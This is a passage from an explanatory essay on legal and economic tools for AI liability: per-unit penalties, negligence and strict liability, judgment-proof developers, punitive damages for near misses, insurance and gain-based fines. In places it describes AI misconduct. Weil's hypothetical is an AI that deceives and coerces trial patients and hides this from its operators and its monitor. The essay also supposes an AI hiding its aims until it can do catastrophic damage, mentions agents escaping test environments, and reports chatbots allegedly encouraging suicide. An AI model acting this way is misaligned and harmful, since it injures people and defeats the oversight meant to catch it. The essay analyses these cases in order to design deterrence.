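Legislators can also set a price for each unit of damage, so courts don't have to value every loss. The US Clean Water Act does this for oil spills. A company responsible for a spill owes a civil penalty of up to a set amount per barrel, even if it was careful, and gross negligence raises the maximum. At the time of the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010, the two maximums, adjusted for inflation, were $1,100 and $4,300 per barrel.

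In the Gulf of Mexico, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The US government put the spill at 4.19 million barrels after subtracting what BP had captured, and BP put it at 2.45 million. At the higher per-barrel penalty rate, which applies to gross negligence, the difference was worth about $7.5 billion. The trial judge, who had already found BP grossly negligent, settled on 3.19 million barrels in January 2015.

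| Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum: 3.19m barrels × $1,100 | $3.5bn |
| Maximum for gross negligence: 3.19m barrels × $4,300 | $13.7bn |
| BP's settlement | $5.5bn |

The settlement came to about $1,724 a barrel, or 40% of the maximum. Up to that maximum, the Act requires the judge to weigh factors including the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability, its efforts to limit the damage and the penalty's economic effect on it. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well but did not run it, paid $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel, although the judge found it had done nothing wrong.

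The per-barrel penalty was a small part of what the spill cost BP. The same settlement included $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, and by 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion. A uniform price also doesn't account for where the oil goes. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez*, or roughly $8,000 a barrel, because the oil reached a remote and sensitive coast. In BP's case, the fixed price meant the government had to prove only how much oil escaped, not what each barrel did to fish, beaches and hotels, although the court still took almost five years to determine the amount.

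AI harms have no common unit like the barrel of oil, but some have natural units of their own. If an attacker used a model to cut off two million electricity customers for ten hours, and the law set a penalty of $20 per customer per hour, the total would be $400 million. Utilities already record outages, so the count would be fairly reliable. A penalty per death would be just as easy to apply, and could start from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life.

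Damages for hacking are harder to set. If AI agents break into 1,000 computers, that number is a poor measure of the damage, because one machine might run a hospital and the other 999 might be idle test servers. Some chatbot legislation sets damages per violation. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, and Ramakrishnan lists a Florida bill with up to $10,000 per violation. If a chatbot sends a child 100 forbidden messages, the maximum under the Florida bill could be $10,000 or $1 million, depending on whether each message counts as a separate violation.

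A workable law would probably need to set a price per unit of harm for the kinds of harm regulators already understand, and use ordinary damages for everything else. The price list would not cover new kinds of harm that later models make possible, and a per-unit price would produce no penalty for a disaster that almost happened.

### What a victim must prove

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan. To recover any damages, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and how large the loss was.

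The duty of care covers physical injury and property damage well, but it covers financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. A human seller would be liable for the fraud, but under existing negligence law neither the model nor the developer would be. Criminal law has a similar gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. Weil warned that the law as it stands might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

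Carelessness is easier to prove when a company's staff objected. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it a day before Google's rival. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day that November. Ramakrishnan would make such cases cheaper to bring by letting the jury infer carelessness without further evidence if a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging suicide. That would raise *p* without making developers liable for every accident.

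Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the view of many scholars that AI is too unpredictable for victims to prove causation. Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so a developer can be liable even if it did not predict the particular output. The more serious problem is showing that the harm would not have happened without the model.

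Suppose criminals attempting a certain cyberattack succeed 40% of the time using search engines and textbooks, and 60% of the time with a model's help. The model is then responsible for a third of the successful attacks. But a civil court normally awards damages only if the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model. For each attack that probability is one third, so the developer pays for none of them. If the success rate without the model were 20%, the probability would be two thirds, and the developer would pay for all of them. Damages in proportion to this probability would avoid the jump from none to all, but American courts have accepted them only in a few kinds of case.

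Defendants also argue that the user's own act broke the chain of causation. American courts traditionally treated suicide as such a break, with exceptions. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The developer, Character.AI, and Google settled *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

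Courts have also disagreed about whether a company is liable when users could have checked its AI's answer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, the journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and Walters could point to no loss. But *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and dismissed the argument that users can check for themselves.

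Even if a victim proves all this, the court may undercount the loss. Most states' wrongful-death laws compensate the family for lost income and companionship, but not for the years of life the person lost. The award for a teenager with no income can therefore fall far below the agencies' $10 million. Small losses tend to go uncompensated. If an agent defrauds 100,000 people of $50 each, the harm is $5 million, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer to recover $50.

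### The House draft of October 2026

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm done by AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

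The draft would replace negligence with strict liability, which could greatly increase deterrence. Suppose victims of the blackout could prove causation and loss in 30% of cases, and could also prove carelessness in half of those, or 15% of the total. Under negligence, the developer would save $10 million by skipping the test and face $7.2 million in expected damages, so it would skip it. Under the draft, running the test would cut its expected damages by $12 million, so it would run it. The draft would do less for victims who struggle to prove that the model caused their loss.

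A Senate proposal by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy is closer to negligence. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Eastland notes that few precedents exist for dividing responsibility between a developer and the business that deploys its agent. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let victims collect full damages from either company, and the two would then divide the amount according to how much each contributed to the harm.

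### How developers can shrink the damages

A developer cannot easily change how much harm a blackout does, but it can limit how much of that harm it is held liable for, for instance by not investigating the risk. Victims might be able to prove carelessness in, say, one blackout out of five if the developer never studied the risk, but in three out of five if its files contain a report warning of it.

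| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No report, no test | 12% × 20% × $400m = $9.6m |
| Report, no test | 12% × 60% × $400m = $28.8m |
| Report and test | $10m, and no damages |

A developer saves money by not studying the risks of its models, even before counting the cost of the study, because the findings could be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main defects of relying on liability, because society depends on developers to discover these risks. Judges can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but not for failing to commission a study. Strict liability weakens the motive to avoid studies because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, although a study might still help them prove causation. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents also help, by creating a record even if the developer does not want one.

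Contracts can also limit damages. In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Such terms don't bind people who haven't agreed to them. One suit against OpenAI concerns a woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. She had not accepted the terms by using ChatGPT herself.

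For harm to strangers, a developer can instead require its business customers to reimburse it. If a customer's AI agent causes a $20 million loss and the customer reimburses the developer in full, the developer ends up paying nothing. In return, a large customer might insist on a lower price or evidence that the model is safe, but a small one probably lacks the bargaining power to do so and the means to inspect the model. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void such reimbursement clauses for frontier developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations".

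Many contracts also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and forbid group claims. If 2% of the 100,000 people defrauded of $50 filed individual claims and won, the developer would pay $100,000 for $5 million of harm. A mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over her son's injuries and had argued that it owed her at most $100. The company denied claiming such a limit. Arbitration can also be expensive for the company, which usually pays most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers one by one, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees before any of them had won.

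Character.AI and Google did not disclose what they paid to settle the *Garcia* cases. Suppose a developer has harmed 20 families, each with a $10 million claim, and a public verdict for the first would lead the other 19 to sue successfully. If a secret settlement meant that only nine of them sued successfully, it would save the developer $100 million. The developer could pay the first family double its loss and still save $90 million. The family might reasonably accept, and later victims would have to find the same evidence themselves. Florida has a law against agreements that conceal a public hazard, but it is uncertain whether the law covers a chatbot or a settlement in federal court.

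## When the developer cannot pay for the harm

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm its model does, but it can collect only what the developer owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Even a company worth billions can be judgment-proof if it could cause a large enough disaster.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how being unable to pay for harm affects safety. Someone with $30,000 would lose everything whether an accident cost others $30,000 or $100,000, so they take precautions as if the worst case cost only $30,000.

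### Precautions that stop at the developer's assets

Suppose a model could help someone cause a $50 billion disaster. Without any safety work the chance is 2%, and each $10 million the developer spends on safety halves it. The first $10 million lowers the chance by one percentage point, which is worth $500 million to society. But if the developer has only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so the same reduction is worth just $5 million to it. That is less than the $10 million the safety work costs, so the developer spends nothing.

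Let *s* be the spending on safety, *z*(*s*) the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the developer's assets. Society does best with the spending that minimizes *s* + *z*(*s*) × *H*. A strictly liable developer whose assets are smaller than the harm minimizes *s* + *z*(*s*) × *A* instead. Society would have it continue until

−*z*′(*s*) × *H* = 1,

where the last dollar of safety work prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The developer stops at

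−*z*′(*s*) × *A* = 1.

Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so a developer with fewer assets stops sooner.

| Developer's assets | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | 2% | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $28 million | 0.29% | $144 million |
| $50 billion or more | $61 million | 0.03% | $14 million |

Adding punitive damages, including the multiplier for accidents that escape detection, would not change the first two rows, because compensation alone would already take everything the developer has.

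A judgment-proof developer also releases too many dangerous models. The developer with $500 million in assets has a 2% chance of losing all of it, so it expects to pay $10 million. It therefore profits from any release that earns more than $10 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

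Shavell found that the problem of too few precautions is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability. If the courts demand $61 million of safety work, a developer that does it avoids liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability the same work only lowers its chance of having to pay. In the example, a developer would do all the work under negligence if it had about $18 billion, but under strict liability only if it had the full $50 billion. Even under negligence, poorer developers would do too little safety work, and careful ones could release too much.

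The largest developers could survive a $50 billion judgment. SpaceX, for example, sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion, although much of a company's market value reflects expected sales, which a disaster might wipe out. But if each life is valued at $10 million, an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, almost six times the valuation SpaceX sought. A start-up might be unable to pay even for the $400 million blackout.

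### Borrowing to have less to lose

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. *Strategic judgment proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) studies owners who borrow so that lenders, rather than accident victims, have first claim on the company's assets.

New York's taxis are one example. Their accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Each cab needed a permit called a medallion, worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that accident victims could seize little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded one permanently disabled man $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

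In Che and Spier's simplified example, an owner needs $300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value and brings in another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the owner the equivalent of $18 and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, which reduces the expected harm by $100. Whether the owner takes care depends on how much they would personally lose in an accident.

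| Arrangement | Owner's loss in an accident | Gain from care | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows $300; lender has first claim | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Borrows $500 and pockets $200; lender has first claim | $0 | $0 | No |
| Borrows $300; victims have first claim | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Borrows $300; lender also liable for the harm | $100 | $10 | No |

The third row shows that putting victims first can backfire. The lender might lose its money, so it charges about 11% interest, which leaves the owner with less to lose. Che and Spier would instead give lenders first claim only up to the $300 the business needs. Victims would be paid before any further loan, so the owner would gain nothing by borrowing more.

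AI developers borrow heavily too. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging to rent chips from a separate company, which would buy them with up to $20 billion of debt and equity. Someone with a claim against xAI could not seize chips that xAI did not own. But companies usually make such deals to raise money cheaply, and this money was to buy equipment for training models. In Che and Spier's harmful case, shown in the second row, the owner borrows more than the business needs and takes out the cash. A developer that borrowed against its data centres to pay its shareholders a large dividend would fit that case much better.

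### What companies did when their liability changed

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs that large companies were handing dangerous work to small ones. They studied hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease many years later, when a small company may already have closed. They used regressions to examine how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Che and Spier report the result as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations, which Ringleb and Wiggins attributed to large companies shutting down risky operations and buying the work from outside.

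Later research weakens that conclusion. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found that oil companies did more of their own work after their liability for spills rose. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared American states as they changed their liability laws for toxic waste. They found that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

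A developer can't easily hand the training of a frontier model to a tiny company, because training costs too much. It could more easily license a finished model to a small company that uses it to run risky agents. But many harms from agents would appear within days, so that company would have less time to disappear than a chemical firm has.

The evidence on parent companies is stronger. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court ruling on who pays to clean up toxic sites when a subsidiary cannot. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that directly operated the polluting facility.

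Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions whose courts already applied a narrow rule. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Their measures to reduce pollution from production fell by 15 to 17%, while output and employment barely changed. The effects were concentrated among less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters.

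This evidence is the closest match to the case of an AI laboratory owned by a rich group. Much safety work is a fixed cost, like much of the pollution control in the study, so a protected parent could cut safety work without selling any less. But a 5 to 9% rise in pollution is modest, and nobody knows whether a similar cut in safety work would raise the risk of a rare disaster by 5% or by much more.

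*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines the reverse case, a 2008 ruling that made some cleanup duties harder to escape through bankruptcy. Lenders, who now stood to lose more, charged the affected companies higher interest, and companies close to bankruptcy released less of the chemicals the ruling covered. Lender liability therefore seems to work better in practice than in the taxi example, perhaps because real lenders can learn something about a borrower's precautions, while Che and Spier's lenders cannot.

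### Texas makes its oil producers post bonds

When an oil well runs dry, somebody must plug it to stop leaks. A small producer could take the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which is typically an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers base the premium on the producer's finances and safety record.

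Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could measure the effect because similar producers came under the rule at different times. From March 2002 onwards, each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, in a month the state had assigned.

Boomhower estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the first year, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7%. The number of unplugged wells that departing producers abandoned each month fell from about 16 to about three. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%, and the drop came from small producers. Small producers' output also fell by about 5%, but larger producers with better records took over most of that lost production.

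Texas offers good evidence that compulsory cover can drive out companies that rely on bankruptcy to escape their liabilities, but its insurers had an easy risk to price. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and Texas has many wells. Insurers have no comparable record for AI disasters.

Bonds also work only if they are large enough. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Producers can also pass on their obligations by transferring their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells often go to low-revenue companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer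 could likewise sell an ageing model to a small company, although the developer might remain liable for how it had trained the model.

### Weil's charge for near misses

After some disasters, there would be no developer left to pay, or no working court to order payment. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts charge developers for such risks earlier, by adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

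Weil imagines an AI system that recruits patients for the trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

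0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

For the charge to deter properly, the developer must expect to pay it. Let *u* be the chance of the catastrophe, *U* its cost, *n* the chance that the release leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, and *D* the punitive damages. The expected charge matches the risk when

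*n* × *D* = *u* × *U*, or *D* = *u* × *U* / *n*.

Weil's $2 billion award is the right size only if such a release is almost certain to lead to a near miss. If one release in four led to a near miss, the award would have to be $8 billion, and if only one in a hundred did, $200 billion. A developer with $50 billion could pay the full award only if at least 4% of such releases led to near misses. If near misses were rarer, it would again be judgment-proof.

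The courts would also have to decide which disasters are too large for ordinary damages. Weil's original paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, but in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he said that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had more insurance.

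Current American law would not allow the $2 billion award, because it is 200 times the compensation and would apply even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The single-digit limit on the ratio of the award to the compensation is harder to change because it comes from the Constitution.

### Objections to charging for near misses

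Developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. In Weil's example, the developer could forbid its system to recruit patients, or it could find out why the system deceives people and train it not to. Only the second would do much to prevent a catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, Weil proposes higher punitive damages when the precautions against the actual accident would also have done more to reduce the catastrophic risk. This gives developers the right incentive, but juries would have to make another difficult estimate.

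An AI system might hide its aims until it could do enormous damage, leaving no earlier, smaller accident for anyone to sue over. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, because developers would then expect never to pay. But he sees no strong reason to think near misses are unlikely. The escapes of AI agents from testing environments in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for his view, since the agents' dangerous behaviour was visible before it caused a catastrophe. They don't establish that the most dangerous systems would also behave dangerously early enough to be noticed.

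Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities, and small differences in those estimates would greatly change the damages. In the interview, Weil mentions a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and, with about eight billion people alive, $80 billion from the second. If the jury thought extinction ten times less likely, the total would fall from $81 billion to $9 billion. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show which estimate was right.

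Weil replies that regulators face the same problem. They need some idea of the risk to decide how strict their rules should be, and they must decide before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed, and can hear experts from both sides. He also argues that juries' estimates can be very rough as long as they are not biased, because a developer's decisions depend on the award it expects on average.

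This last argument fails when overestimates exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $1 billion would pay either $200 million or $1 billion, an average of $600 million. If juries always awarded exactly $2 billion, it would pay $1 billion every time. Rough estimates therefore reduce deterrence most for the developers already hardest to deter.

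### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay for the risk from the day they released a model, even if no near miss followed. An insurer might also be more cautious than a developer that underestimates the danger.

Few judgment-proof companies would voluntarily buy enough insurance. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

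Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. Suppose the developer with $500 million may release its model only if its assets and insurance total $10 billion. If the insurer can check the developer's safety work and adjust the premium, the developer behaves as if it had $10 billion to lose. It spends about $38 million on safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 2% to 0.14%.

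If the insurer can't check the developer's safety work, it has to assume there will be none, and charges about $190 million. The developer pays the same premium whatever it does, so it still spends nothing on safety. The developer also has only about $310 million left to lose, which can reduce the care a customer takes. The premium does discourage some releases, because a model must now earn enough to cover it.

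A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell found that this can work better than insurance when insurers can't observe how careful the insured party is, because it doesn't weaken the incentive to take care. But it shuts out every company below the minimum, including those whose models would do more good than harm. For AI, the choice between the two depends largely on whether an outside auditor can tell good safety work from bad. An insurer can easily confirm that a developer ran a test, but it may not know how much the test reduced the risk.

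### The nuclear model

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large power plant buys $500 million of cover from private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, even if they had no part in the accident. With roughly 95 reactors, the total cover is about $16 billion.

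The Act frees the operator from liability above that total, leaving Congress to decide what else to do for the victims. Claims under the scheme have never exceeded it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, or roughly 12 times what the American scheme could pay.

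In an AI version, five developers that each promised $10 billion would cover the $50 billion disaster in the earlier example without having to set the money aside in advance. Each would also have a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

However, the nuclear formula would do little to deter the company that causes the accident, because an operator owes the same contribution per reactor whether the accident happens at its own plant or a competitor's. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, such as strict federal regulation and the risk of losing a valuable plant, but a developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid would still have its data centres. An AI scheme would need to charge the responsible developer much more than the others, or vary contributions with each developer's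 safety record.

Weil rejects the model for another reason. Price-Anderson places the largest losses on the public, which he thinks makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk in other ways. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

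### What insurers have been willing to cover

In 2025 insurers began to sell policies for AI failures, but mostly to businesses that use AI. The start-up Armilla offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a chatbot performs worse than expected. In Armilla's example, a company could claim if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This arrangement is preferable under Shavell's theory.

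Other insurers were trying to exclude AI claims from their ordinary policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. A business whose policy had such an exclusion might be unable to pay its share of the damages, leaving victims to pursue the developer.

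The developers themselves had little insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the cost of the blackout, and 0.6% of the $50 billion disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

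An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Car insurers can rely on most of their customers not crashing on the same day, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. If a law had required $10 billion of cover in that market, a developer would probably have had to find most of the money itself. Rich developers might have managed it, but a start-up would have had to keep its model off the market.

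## Penalties based on the money gained or saved

A developer that skips a $10 million safety test usually does so to keep the $10 million. A gain-based penalty removes that incentive by charging slightly more than the gain divided by *p*, the chance of paying. In the running example, the gain divided by *p* is $50 million, whether the developer's revenue is $10 billion, $1 billion or zero. A penalty based on revenue or compute cost matches that amount only for developers of a certain size, so the gain is a natural benchmark for judging the other bases.

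However, a gain-based penalty enforces bad rules as firmly as good ones. In the earlier example, the wasteful second test cost $50 million. The gain-based penalty for skipping it would be $250 million, so every developer would run the test. The harm-based fine of $200 million was low enough for them to skip it.

### How the EPA prices a late filter

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has calculated violators' gains for decades. Its policy is that a civil penalty should at least recapture those gains, according to EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005). Its staff usually estimate them with a computer model called BEN.

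BEN counts avoided costs, which the company never pays, and delayed costs, which it pays late. Delay benefits the company because it can use the money in the meantime. NEWMOA (2022), an association of environmental agencies in the north-eastern United States, lists hiring, advertising and research as possible uses.

EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists BEN's main inputs as the costs of complying and the dates when the violation began, when the company complied and when it will pay the penalty. BEN compares the cost of complying on time with what the company actually spent, both valued at the date the violation began. It then adds interest up to the day of payment.

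Suppose a factory should have installed a $1 million filter and spent $50,000 at the end of each year maintaining it. It installs the filter two years late and pays the penalty a year after that. At 8% interest, ignoring tax, inflation and the filter's later replacement, the gain from the delay is about $292,000.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bought two years late | $1m − $1m / 1.08² | $143,000 |
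| Two years' maintenance avoided | $50,000 / 1.08 + $50,000 / 1.08² | $89,000 |
| Gain when the violation began | sum of the two | $232,000 |
| Gain when the factory pays | × 1.08³ | $292,000 |

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4%, the gain would be about $191,000. Companies have challenged BEN's method in court since 1988. At trial, the EPA typically relies on an expert's independent analysis rather than BEN, according to its notice in the Federal Register (1996). The EPA looked for alternatives to BEN but found none it considered legitimate.

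BEN does not adjust for the chance that a violator isn't caught. If the EPA caught one such factory in five and charged each one it caught $292,000, factories would keep, on average, four-fifths of their gain. But the EPA treats the gain as a minimum penalty and can add to it for the seriousness of the violation and the company's record.

### Why a small underestimate can matter so much

In a 1994 article, Polinsky and Shavell compare gain and harm as bases for liability. They accept that the price of pollution equipment may be easier to establish than the harm from pollution, but still think basing liability on that price could be a mistake. If someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender pays $950 and keeps $50. The act is then worthwhile for the offender whether it does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the court charged for the harm instead,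 it could underestimate $200,000 of harm by half and still deter the act.

They illustrated this with a simulated population of one million people. Each person's gain from the act and the harm it caused both varied between $1 and $100. A person was liable only if the court judged the harm greater than the gain. Welfare was the total gain minus the total harm from the acts people chose to commit.

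| Largest error in gain | Largest error in harm | Welfare lost with gain-based liability | Welfare lost with harm-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 32% | under 1% |
| $1 | $25 | 35% | 4% |

A $1 error does so much damage because people in the simulation know in advance what mistake the court will make. The court underestimates the gain of about a third of them, and those people go ahead no matter how much harm they will do. With harm-based liability, a $1 error only changes the decisions of people whose gain is within about $1 of the harm.

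The result is much weaker if people know only that the court is right on average. Someone whose act would do enormous harm then expects to repay the whole gain, and under the model's assumptions this is just enough to deter them. Harm is still the better base, but the two bases differ only for acts whose harm is close to the gain. The danger for AI law is therefore that developers know the estimate will be too low. BEN would often underestimate a developer's gain because it leaves out the profit from releasing earlier.

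Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the act always causes harm. When it might not, a gain-based penalty charged only after an injury is too small. In their example, an act brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. The offender expects to repay only $50, and so goes ahead. The state can avoid this by penalising the act itself, for example by fining a developer for skipping a test.

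Polinsky and Shavell also suggest a remedy for underestimates: charge the estimated gain plus a margin. If a regulator put the cost of the $10 million test at $7 million, the fine would be $35 million and the expected penalty $7 million, so the developer would skip the test. Adding half raises the fine to $52.5 million and the expected penalty to $10.5 million, slightly more than the test costs. Where only careless people are liable, Polinsky and Shavell think such a penalty might even be better than one based on harm, because smaller sums should cost less to impose. They cite a finding that, in American injury cases not involving cars, legal costs came to almost a dollar for every dollar the defendant was liable for.

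### When the violator has limited assets

Polinsky and Shavell's model puts no limit on what an offender can pay. Harm-based liability can still deter when the estimate of harm is far off, because the harm is often many times the gain, but that margin doesn't help if the offender lacks the assets to pay. The developer with $500 million in assets, whose model could cause a $50 billion disaster, spent nothing on safety when it faced only damages after the event, though the best amount to spend was $61 million.

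Suppose a regulator instead required the $61 million of safety work and fined one offender in five. The gain-based fine would be $305 million, or $366 million with a 20% margin. The developer could pay the larger fine, and its expected penalty of about $73 million would exceed the cost of the work.

Basing the fine for skipped work on expected harm would also deter this developer. The work prevents almost $1 billion of expected harm, so the fine would be about $4.9 billion. The developer could pay only $500 million of that, but a one-in-five chance of losing everything is still an expected loss of $100 million. Much of the improvement therefore comes from fining the skipped work before any disaster. The gain-based fine also leaves the company solvent and doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. If the regulator caught only one offender in ten, neither fine would deter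 the developer, because it would risk an expected $50 million to save $61 million.

### What a developer gains by neglecting safety

The direct savings are staff time and compute. A regulator could estimate both from payroll records, computing logs and market prices, much as the EPA estimates the cost of a filter. This works best when the law names a specific precaution. If the law imposes only a general duty to take reasonable care, the regulator can't estimate the savings until somebody decides what the developer should have done.

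A developer's public promises can help fill that gap. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured so far for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team had never received it. If a developer promised $200 million of compute and delivered $20 million, the saving would be $180 million. A court would still have to decide whether the promise was legally binding or had misled anyone.

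Releasing a model earlier can be worth far more than the money saved by skipping a test. In the earlier example, a developer of Anthropic's size took in an extra $130 million by releasing a model one week sooner. If half of that was profit, the developer gained $65 million from the earlier release and saved $10 million by skipping the test, for a total of $75 million.

| Gain the regulator counts | Fine at a one-in-five chance | Developer's expected profit from skipping the test |
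|---|---|---|
| Saved costs only: $10m | $50m | $65m |
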